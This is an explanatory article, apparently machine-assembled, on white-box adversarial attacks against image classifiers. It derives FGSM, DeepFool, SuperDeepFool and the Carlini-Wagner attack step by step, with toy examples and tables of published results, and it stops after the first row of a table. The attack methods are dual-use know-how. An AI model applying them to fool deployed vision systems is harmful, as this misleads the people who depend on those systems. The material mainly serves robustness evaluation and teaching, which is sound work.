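# The Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and PGD attacks on image classifiers, and how they differ from universal perturbations

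## What is an image-specific adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values that makes a classifier put the image in the wrong class, although a person would still see the same thing in it. An image-specific perturbation is computed for one image and need not work on any other. DeepFool (2015), the Carlini-Wagner attack (2016) and projected gradient descent, or PGD (2017), are three standard methods for computing such perturbations, and all three start from scratch with every new image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues contrasted this with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker computes once and then adds to any image.

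The problem is more than a decade old and nobody has solved it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly and 0% under attack. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and the attacks could shift each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. Networks trained to resist attack do much better. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at the same limit.

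### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of h by w pixels has hw numbers, and a colour image has three times as many, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If the values are scaled so that 0 is the darkest and 1 is the brightest, the image is a vector x in [0,1]ⁿ, where n is the number of values. For an image from the CIFAR-10 dataset, n is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and for a typical ImageNet input it is 150,528.

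The network turns x into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write them Z(x). A final step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so this is also the class with the highest logit, and an attack can work with either quantity. (Notation varies. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, use f for the logits and a small z for the softmax output, nearly the reverse of Carlini and Wagner.)

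A toy case with two pixels and three classes is small enough to work through by hand. Let the image be x = (0.6, 0.2), and let the logits be

Z_A = 3x₁, Z_B = 4x₂, Z_C = 0.9

The scores are then 1.8, 0.8 and 0.9, so the model predicts A, which we take to be the correct class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities of about 0.56, 0.21 and 0.23. Class C's score is 0.9 whatever the pixels are, so the model predicts C only when both other scores are below 0.9. These scores, or logits, are linear in the pixels. Most of the difficulty in attacking a real network comes from its logits being nonlinear.

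Attacks also need a number that measures how badly the classifier is doing. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the same quantity that training tries to reduce. For an image x and a label y it is

J(x, y) = −log F(x)_y

The loss is 0 when the model gives label y a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. In the toy case, J(x, A) is about 0.57. The loss alone does not always determine whether the model's answer is right. With three classes, the answer is always right if the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), because the correct class then has more than half the probability. It is always wrong if the loss is above log 3 (about 1.10), because the correct class then has less than a third. Between those values, it depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other two classes.

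Training adjusts the network's parameters θ, while an attacker keeps them fixed and examines how the loss changes with the image. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(x, y), has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, computes all n entries in a single backward pass. For the toy image and label A, the gradient is about (−1.31, 0.83), so darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss.

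Computing this gradient directly requires access to the model. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define a white-box attack as one with complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD are all white-box attacks. Wiyatno and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely have such access, but they defend the assumption as a way to measure the worst case. Carlini and Wagner call the assumption realistic because an attacker who sees only outputs can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the results against the original.

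### The size of a perturbation

Write δ for the perturbation, so that the modified image is x + δ. Three measures of its size dominate the literature, all of them written as L_p norms, ‖δ‖ₚ. For δ = (0.03, −0.04) they come out as follows:

- L0, the number of pixels that change: 2.
- L2, the ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- L∞, the largest change to any single value: 0.04.

The choice of norm matters a great deal on a real image. Shifting every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of only 0.031, but an L2 size of 1.74 and an L0 size of 1,024, which is every pixel in the picture. (Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values change.) Turning a single grey-scale pixel from black to white gives an L0 size of 1, the smallest possible, but an L∞ size that is also 1, the largest possible. An L∞ limit therefore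 allows faint changes everywhere, while an L0 limit allows drastic changes in a few places. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly, and they adopt all three because earlier work had used them.

Differences in pixel scale often cause confusion. Carlini and Wagner report sizes for values between 0 and 1, while Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, use whole numbers from 0 to 255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limit their universal perturbations to an L∞ size of 10 or an L2 size of 2,000. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives the L∞ limit as 10/255. Dividing by 255 also converts L2 sizes, so the L2 limit for universal perturbations becomes about 7.8 on the 0–1 scale. L0 sizes are the same on both scales because L0 is a count.

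### True, predicted and target labels

An attack on an image involves up to three labels. The true label y is the correct class in the dataset. The predicted label, often written ŷ(x), is the class the model gives the unmodified image, whether or not it is correct. The target label t is a wrong class that the attacker wants the model to output. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs t, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the predicted class changes at all. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

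Definitions of an adversarial perturbation differ in whether they refer to the predicted label or the true label, and papers rarely point this out. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines it as the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and its formula does not include the true label. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) requires the output to differ from the true label. The two definitions agree whenever the model classifies the original image correctly. If the correct class of the toy image were B, the model would already be wrong, so δ = 0 would satisfy the true-label definition, while the predicted-label definition would still require the prediction to change from A.

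### The two problems that attacks solve

An attacker wants a perturbation that is both small and damaging, but these aims conflict. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks into two families by which aim is the constraint.

A minimum-norm attack fixes the damage and minimises the size:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

The last condition, the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner both belong to this family. DeepFool replaces y with the predicted label, and the original Carlini-Wagner attack requires the output to equal a target label t.

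A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size ε, the budget, and maximises the damage:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

PGD searches for the perturbation that maximises the classifier's loss within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, called the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call this the inner maximisation, because it sits inside the larger problem of finding model parameters that keep the worst-case loss low. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes tests with all three attacks in which only PGD gets a budget (8/255), because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner have none to set.

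An exact solution to the minimum-norm problem would give more information than a fixed-budget attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget ε. Scionis and colleagues express it as the share whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. If these smallest perturbations measure 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 for four images, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.03 and 25% at 0.06, and the same four numbers give it for any other budget. Each run of a fixed-budget attack gives only one point on the curve of robust accuracy against budget. Scionis and colleagues think the whole curve is worth having because two models' curves can cross, so the model that is more robust at one budget can be less robust at another. Fixed-budget attacks can also be used to search for the smallest perturbation, as Cinà and colleagues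 do by rerunning them at different budgets to find the smallest budget that works.

Neither problem has a closed-form solution for a deep network, so every attack is an approximation that can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. A minimum-norm attack may return a perturbation that works when a smaller one exists. When a fixed-budget attack fails, another perturbation within the budget may still succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

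### L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method

Research on evading classifiers is older than the current interest in deep networks, and Kurakin and colleagues cite work from 2004. The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the minimum-norm problem in its targeted form, with L2 as the measure of size: find the smallest δ for which the model outputs a chosen label t. Since that is hard to solve directly, they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

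minimise c‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

The loss here refers to the target label, so making it small pushes the model towards t. The constant c sets the price of size. With a large c the image barely moves and keeps its old label; with a small c the label changes, but the perturbation may be bigger than it needs to be. Szegedy and colleagues solved the penalised problem repeatedly for different values of c, each time with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients. (They describe a search for the minimum c that works. As the formula stands, the smallest successful perturbation should go with the largest such c.)

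The method found adversarial examples for every network and every sample tested. It altered a set of pictures that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, had classified correctly, so that the network labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two steps on the 0–255 scale. Random noise is much less effective. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset right after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hard for a person to read. Adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

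Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such perturbations exist because networks behave too much like linear functions. Take a linear score w·x and change every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score. The score goes up by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The L∞ size of the change is still ε, however large n becomes, so in an image with thousands of values many invisible changes add up to one large effect. Researchers have since proposed other causes, and Salvatore and colleagues still call the origin of adversarial examples mysterious. But the linear picture led straight to an attack, the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

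δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

For small δ, the loss at x + δ is roughly J(x, y) plus the dot product of δ with the gradient. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in magnitude, the dot product is largest when every entry is +ε or −ε, with the sign of the matching gradient entry. The step uses only the gradient's signs, so a pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as a pixel with a huge one. In practice, the attacker also clips the result to the valid pixel range. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

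FGSM is a fixed-budget attack that computes one gradient, whereas L-BFGS runs a long optimisation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard timed both on a CIFAR-10 network using a 2015 laptop. FGSM took 0.18 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds, but the FGSM perturbations were about five times as large. Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless used FGSM with ε = 0.25 to reach an error rate on MNIST of 99.9% with a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% with a deeper network.

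FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within an L∞ budget for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. For a deep network, the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, so a single full-length step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues measured this on Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. FGSM halved its accuracy at the smallest budgets they tried, starting from ε = 2 on the 0–255 scale, but accuracy fell little further until ε passed 32. Taking several smaller steps, and recomputing the gradient before each one, lowered accuracy more than FGSM did at every budget below 48.

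## How does DeepFool find the nearest decision boundary?

DeepFool, introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats a deep network as if it were linear around the current image. A linear classifier's decision boundaries are flat, so a single formula gives the shortest step across the nearest one. DeepFool takes that step, then repeats the process from the new image until the label changes. It computes the length of each step from the model's scores, whereas FGSM takes a single step whose length the attacker has to choose in advance.

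### Two classes

Suppose a model has two classes and one score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value. The model predicts one class when f(x) is positive and the other when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0, which is a line for two pixel values and a hyperplane for more.

A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, so it reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). Many perturbations satisfy that equation. Since w·r can never exceed ‖w‖‖r‖ in magnitude, all of them have an L2 length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖, and only one, parallel to w, is that short:

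r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

For a linear classifier, the shortest path from an image to the decision boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. Its length is the absolute value of the image's score divided by the length of the weight vector w, so an image with a score of 10 is only 0.01 from the boundary if w has length 1,000.

The score of a deep network is a curved function of the pixels, so w and b do not exist. DeepFool uses the tangent at the current image xᵢ instead:

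f(xᵢ + r) ≈ f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r

The right-hand side is linear in r, with the gradient in the place of w, and the shortest step to its zero is

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

The tangent is only an approximation, so the new image xᵢ + rᵢ may fall short of the true boundary or go past it. If the label has not changed, DeepFool computes the gradient at the new image and steps again. The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

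### More than two classes

With several classes, the predicted class has a boundary with each of its rivals. Write ŷ for the label that the model predicts for the original image. The boundary between ŷ and a rival class k is where their logits are equal, so the difference Z_k − Z_ŷ can play the part of f. The estimated distance to that boundary is

|Z_k(xᵢ) − Z_ŷ(xᵢ)| / ‖∇Z_k(xᵢ) − ∇Z_ŷ(xᵢ)‖

DeepFool computes this for every rival and moves towards the nearest boundary. The full loop is:

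1. Record the predicted label ŷ and start from x₀ = x.
2. For every other class k, compute the score gap g_k = Z_k(xᵢ) − Z_ŷ(xᵢ) and the gradient gap w_k = ∇Z_k(xᵢ) − ∇Z_ŷ(xᵢ).
3. Find the class l with the smallest |g_k| / ‖w_k‖.
4. Add the step rᵢ = |g_l| w_l / ‖w_l‖² to the image.
5. If the model still predicts ŷ, return to step 2.
6. Otherwise, add up the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

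DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1 + η because the loop often converges to a point on the boundary itself, where two classes tie. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set η to 0.02, which is enough to push the image across.

In the toy classifier from the previous section, the image is (0.6, 0.2), the logits are 3x₁, 4x₂ and 0.9, and the model predicts A. The two rivals compare as follows:

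| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap to A | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Gradient gap | (−3, 4) | (−3, 0) |
| Length of gradient gap | 5 | 3 |
| Distance to boundary | 0.2 | 0.3 |

C has the higher score, yet its boundary is farther away. Nothing can raise C's score, so the only way to reach C is to lower A's by darkening the first pixel. B's score rises with the second pixel, so an attacker can close that gap from both ends. DeepFool therefore moves towards B:

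r = (1.0 / 25) × (−3, 4) = (−0.12, 0.16)

The new image is (0.48, 0.36), where A and B both score 1.44. Multiplying the perturbation by 1.02 gives (−0.1224, 0.1632), which lowers A's score to about 1.433, raises B's to about 1.453, and changes the label. The perturbation has an L2 length of 0.204, compared with the exact minimum of 0.2. One step is enough because these logits are exactly linear.

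For any linear classifier, the images that receive label ŷ form a polyhedron with at most one face per rival, and DeepFool finds the nearest face exactly. For a deep network the region has curved sides, and at each step DeepFool approximates it by the polyhedron of points x that satisfy, for every k,

Z_k(xᵢ) − Z_ŷ(xᵢ) + (∇Z_k(xᵢ) − ∇Z_ŷ(xᵢ))·(x − xᵢ) ≤ 0

The DeepFool paper prints this formula with x in place of x − xᵢ. At x = xᵢ the formula should equal the score gap, but the printed version does not. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) includes the offset in the same linearisation. The error does not affect the algorithm, which uses only the two gaps.

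DeepFool pushes an image toward the class whose decision boundary is nearest, so the attacker cannot choose the wrong label. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) therefore describe DeepFool as having no targeted form in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*.

### What the code does differently

Existing implementations of DeepFool differ from the paper in small ways. CleverHans, the library that Papernot and colleagues document, and *deepfool.py*, a PyTorch version on GitHub, both work on logits. By default, they compare only the ten highest-scoring classes and stop after 50 steps even if the label has not changed. CleverHans picks the ten classes again at every step, while the PyTorch code keeps the ten from the original image.

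DeepFool needs much less computation if it searches only some of the classes. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) put the number of passes through the network at 2CK for C classes and K steps, with K about 3. That comes to about 6,000 passes per image for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 60 for ten classes. However, a search restricted to ten classes cannot find a boundary with any other class, however near it may be.

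Both programs also add a tiny constant when they compute the step. Without it, the loop could get stuck on the toy example. After one exact step, A and B tie. If the program breaks the tie in favour of A, the score gap is 0, so every further step has length 0 until the loop reaches its limit of 50 steps. The 1.02 factor does not prevent this if the program applies it only after the loop, as CleverHans does. The PyTorch code applies the factor before each test of the label, so it has already tested the perturbation it returns.

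The DeepFool step ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. CleverHans clips the image after each step, and Croce and Hein also describe the original method as projecting first and clipping afterwards. If a pixel is already black and the step would darken it, clipping cancels that part of the step. The image can then fall short of the boundary that the step was calculated to reach, and later iterations have to cover the remaining distance. Croce and Hein's own attack, FAB, instead includes the pixel limits in the projection.

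### The L∞ version

The same reasoning works for other norms. By the argument behind FGSM, an L∞ budget of ε can change a linear score by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. Closing a score gap g therefore takes a budget of |g|/‖w‖₁, and DeepFool's rule becomes

- choose the class l with the smallest |g_k| / ‖w_k‖₁;
- take the step rᵢ = (|g_l| / ‖w_l‖₁) sign(w_l).

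In the toy case, the distance to B is 1.0/7, or about 0.143, and the distance to C is 0.9/3 = 0.3. B is closer, so the step is (−0.143, 0.143), which again produces a tie between A and B. Its largest entry is smaller than the 0.16 of the L2 solution, but its L2 length is slightly greater, at 0.202.

A DeepFool step has the same form as an FGSM step, but it follows the gradient of the difference between two logits instead of the gradient of the loss, and its formula determines ε. When the perturbation is measured in an L_p norm with p > 1, the denominator of that formula uses the L_q norm, where q = p/(p − 1). This is the L2 norm for L2 perturbations and the L1 norm for L∞ perturbations.

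### Why a few steps are enough

With only one pixel, the two-class step reduces to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)/f′(xᵢ), which is Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. With thousands of pixels, one equation has infinitely many solutions, so DeepFool takes the shortest step that solves the linearised equation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that numerical analysts already knew this as the normal flow algorithm. Walker and Watson (1990) had analysed its convergence for curve-tracing methods in *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems*. DeepFool is also a form of gradient descent that computes its step size from the score and the gradient, so the step size needs no tuning.

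Newton's method converges very quickly near a solution, and DeepFool inherits this in the two-class case. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, give a proof for smooth two-class models. Suppose that around the image the gradient never gets shorter than ζ, and that it changes by at most β per unit of distance. The error of the tangent approximation is then at most β/2 times the square of the step just taken. Dividing by the gradient's length gives the next step:

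‖rᵢ₊₁‖ ≤ (β / 2ζ) ‖rᵢ‖²

If β/2ζ is 1 and the first step has length 0.1, the second is at most 0.01 and the third at most 0.0001. The DeepFool paper's proposition requires a boundary point within (ζ/β)² of the image. That cannot be quite right, because whether the condition holds would depend on the pixel scale. Based on the inequality, the limit should be proportional to ζ/β. A strongly curved boundary makes β large, and if the boundary is also far from the image, the guarantee no longer holds.

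Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool converges in fewer than three iterations on their networks, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report fewer than four on modern ones. However, the proof guarantees convergence only to some point on the boundary, which may not be the nearest.

### The 2015 results

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the two attacks available at the time, FGSM and L-BFGS, on six networks. They measured each perturbation's size relative to the image as ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂, so a value of 0.02 means that the perturbation's L2 norm is 2% of the image's. They called the average of this ratio over the test set (for ImageNet, the validation set) the network's robustness. Since FGSM needs a perturbation budget ε, they gave it the smallest one that made the network misclassify 90% of the images.

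| Network and dataset | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS | DeepFool time | FGSM time | L-BFGS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.11 s | 0.02 s | over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 s | 0.01 s | over 2 s |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 1.1 s | 0.18 s | over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 | 0.22 s | 0.05 s | over 7 s |
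| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | 0.51 s | 0.05 s | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | 0.80 s | 0.08 s | – |

The times are per image, measured on a 2015 laptop for the first four networks and on a graphics card for the two ImageNet networks. DeepFool was more than 30 times as fast as L-BFGS and still found slightly smaller perturbations. On the two ImageNet networks, perturbations averaging less than 0.3% of the image's L2 norm were enough to change the predicted class.

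The comparison with FGSM somewhat overstates DeepFool's advantage. FGSM used one ε for a whole dataset, large enough to change the classification of nearly all the images, so images close to a boundary were perturbed far more than necessary. FGSM also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits L∞ but makes the perturbation larger than necessary under L2. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the test with the L∞ version of DeepFool and measured perturbations in L∞, the gap narrowed. On the NIN network, DeepFool averaged 0.008 and FGSM 0.024, a factor of 3, compared with a factor of 5 under L2. On the other three small networks, the L∞ factor was between 1.9 and 2.8.

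### Why the result is not the smallest perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described their algorithm as greedy and without a guarantee of reaching the optimum, but they believed that its perturbations were close to minimal. The comparison with L-BFGS supported them at the time. Later measurements have been less kind, and a curved two-pixel example shows what goes wrong. Take a two-class model with the score

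f(x) = x₂ − 0.1 − 5(x₁ − 0.5)²

and the image (0.6, 0.9). The score is 0.75 and the gradient is (−1, 1), so DeepFool's first step is (0.375, −0.375), with a length of 0.530. It lands at (0.975, 0.525), where the score is about −0.70. The label has changed and the loop ends. But the nearest point on the boundary is about (0.881, 0.826), only 0.291 from the original image.

The perturbation is longer than necessary for two reasons. First, the step went well past the boundary, and the loop ended there because it stops at the first misclassified image. Stopping where the same line crosses the boundary would have cut the length to 0.334. Second, the step was perpendicular to the tangent model's boundary rather than the real one, which accounts for the remaining excess.

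More steps would not necessarily have helped. Each step takes the shortest route from the current image xᵢ, not from the original image x₀, so the steps can add up to a larger perturbation than necessary. Croce and Hein note that DeepFool looks for the boundary quickly but has no mechanism for staying near the original image. Similarly, Brau and colleagues point out that the stopping rule ensures that the label changes but doesn't limit how far the perturbation is from the minimum.

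Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured both errors on real networks. Shortening a minimal perturbation at all should make it fail. They shrank DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by various factors, and on a ResNet-18 the success rate fell sharply only at around 0.9 of the original length. A typical perturbation was therefore about 10% longer than necessary, even for the direction it took.

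The direction of DeepFool's perturbations was much worse. A minimal perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient there is 1. The average cosine for DeepFool was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network of the kind Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used in 2015. It was only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a larger Wide ResNet, which correspond to angles of about 82 and 78 degrees. The belief that DeepFool comes close to the minimum was therefore more reasonable for networks of that time than for later ones.

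### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool, or SDF, adds a correction of the direction. After ordinary DeepFool steps have reached a misclassified image x₀ + r, it computes the gradient gap w between the new label and the old one at that image. It then keeps only the part of r that is parallel to w:

r ← (r·w / ‖w‖²) w

Projecting the perturbation r onto w gives it length ‖r‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the projection can only shorten it. If the shorter perturbation no longer changes the label, DeepFool runs again from the image it produces. Finally, a line search shrinks the perturbation until it just crosses the boundary.

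In the curved example, the gradient at (0.975, 0.525) is (−4.75, 1). Projecting (0.375, −0.375) onto it gives about (0.435, −0.092), which is much closer to horizontal. The line search then shortens this vector to a length of 0.291, within 0.001 of the true minimum.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of mixing the two kinds of step on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool alone gave a median L2 size of 0.15. Alternating single DeepFool steps with single projections gave 0.13, and three projections after each DeepFool step gave 0.14. Running DeepFool all the way to a misclassified image before each projection did best, at 0.10. They suspect that repeated projections undo the progress towards the boundary, though they offer this as speculation. The best variant became the standard SDF, and on larger networks the improvement over DeepFool was greater:

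| Network | DeepFool: median L2 size | DeepFool: gradients per image | SDF: median L2 size | SDF: gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 14 | 0.09 | 25 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 19 | 0.10 | 32 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 | 23 | 0.09 | 37 |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist attack, ImageNet | 1.36 | 34 | 0.80 | 49 |
| Network trained to resist attack, MNIST | 5.31 | 43 | 1.37 | 52 |

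On the three ordinary networks, DeepFool's median was about three times SDF's. On the MNIST network it was nearly four times as large, and DeepFool failed to change the label of 6.6% of the images, while SDF changed the label of every image. SDF needs more gradients, though fewer than twice as many on each of these five networks. (On the small CIFAR-10 network it needed 32 to DeepFool's 14.) The cosines were also higher with SDF, at 0.72 compared with 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 compared with 0.21 on the Wide ResNet, though still some way below 1.

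To separate the effect of SDF's new direction from that of the line search, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also ran DeepFool with a line search. On an ordinary Wide ResNet, the line search reduced DeepFool's perturbations from 0.19 to 0.16, while SDF reached 0.10 without one, so the direction mattered more. The line search mattered more on one network trained to resist attack, where it reduced DeepFool's perturbations from 1.36 to 1.13, and SDF with a line search reached only 1.04. Adding a line search to DeepFool takes little compute and is worth doing in any case.

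SDF also has an L∞ version. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attack, it reduced the median perturbation size from DeepFool's 0.031 to 0.019 and from 0.043 to 0.027. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, so judging by DeepFool alone, about half the images would seem to withstand an attack of that size on the first network. SDF fooled that network on half the images with perturbations of about 5/255 or less.

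DeepFool overestimates some networks' robustness by a larger factor than others', so these errors also distort comparisons between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Max-pooling more than doubled the median perturbation found by DeepFool, from 0.40 to 0.90, but raised the median found by SDF only from 0.16 to 0.21. Max-pooling did help, but most of the improvement measured with DeepFool arose because its perturbations were further from the minimum on the network with max-pooling.

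SDF is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation either. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove separate convergence results for the DeepFool step and the projection, but not for the two together. Meeting the boundary at a right angle is also necessary but not sufficient for a perturbation to be the smallest. If the image in the curved example is moved to (0.5, 0.9), the gradient points straight along the second pixel. DeepFool travels 0.8 to the boundary at (0.5, 0.1) and meets it at a right angle, so the projection changes nothing, although boundary points on either side are only 0.387 from the image.

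Croce and Hein note that finding the exact minimum perturbation is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, so a fast method that always finds it is unlikely to exist. Brau and colleagues search for the boundary along a single straight line from the original image, in the direction of the gradient there, and prove a bound on the error only for images close enough to the boundary.

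## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack balance distance against misclassification?

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that stays positive until the model outputs the target label. A constant c sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike DeepFool, the attack always measures distance from the original image, so moving farther from that image than necessary increases the sum. Carlini and Wagner built versions for L2, L0 and L∞ to break defensive distillation, a training method that had stopped existing attacks.

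### From a condition to a penalty

The L2 attack starts from the minimum-norm problem in its targeted form:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² subject to ŷ(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Gradient descent cannot work with the condition on the label, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the model outputs t, and add that function to the objective:

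minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar approach with L-BFGS, but they multiplied the size of the perturbation by the constant. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the constant c multiplies the penalty for missing the target label, so a larger c pushes harder towards that label.

The function they settled on is a margin loss, built from the gap between two logits:

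f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than the target. With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the target's logit falls short of that value, and f drops to 0 once the two are equal. After that, only the distance term has a gradient, and minimising it moves the image back towards the original, so the minimum lies on the decision boundary. With κ above 0, f keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds the largest other logit by κ. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results and larger values for a separate test, described below.

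Setting c too high can make the perturbations larger than necessary, because gradient descent does not always find the minimum. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations got larger. If gradient descent always found the minimum, a large c would not cause this problem when κ = 0. Suppose that for some c the minimum is a perturbation δ* that reaches the target, so its penalty is 0. Raising c leaves the sum for δ* unchanged and cannot lower the sum for any other perturbation, so δ* is still the minimum.

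### The two-pixel example

In the toy classifier the image is (0.6, 0.2), the logits are 3x₁, 4x₂ and 0.9, and the model predicts A. Take B as the target. A is the strongest rival near the image, and B trails it by 1 + 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. Setting the gradient of the whole sum to zero gives

δ = (c/2) × (−3, 4)

and at that point B still trails by 1 − 12.5c. The smallest sufficient c is therefore 0.08, with δ = (−0.12, 0.16), the same as DeepFool's step before the extra 2%. At c = 0.04 the attack stops halfway, at (−0.06, 0.08), with A still 0.5 ahead. Moving any further would add more to the distance term than it took off the penalty.

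With C as the target, the gap is 0.9 + 3δ₁, which does not depend on the second pixel. The minimum is at δ₁ = −1.5c, so the smallest sufficient c is 0.2 and the attack returns (−0.3, 0). The smallest sufficient c differs between the two targets, so the attack searches for it again each time.

Setting κ to 0.5 with target B moves the stopping point past the boundary, to (−0.18, 0.24). B then leads A by 0.5, and the perturbation grows from 0.2 to 0.3.

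The attack also does better than DeepFool on the curved example from the previous section, where DeepFool travelled 0.530 and the nearest boundary point was 0.291 away. If that example's score is used as the gap, gradient descent with c just above 0.148 ends at the nearest point. The distance term keeps pulling the modified image back towards the original, which stops it from running straight across the boundary as it did with DeepFool.

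### Seven losses compared

Many functions besides the margin loss are negative or zero exactly when the attack has succeeded. Carlini and Wagner tried seven, each with three ways of keeping pixel values valid (explained in the next subsection), on 1,000 random MNIST instances. The table gives the average L2 size of the successful perturbations, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. "Easiest target" counts only the wrong class that required the smallest perturbation.

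| Loss | Easiest target, tanh | Easiest target, clipped | Easiest target, projected | Random target, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy | 2.46 | 2.93 | 2.31 | 4.35 |
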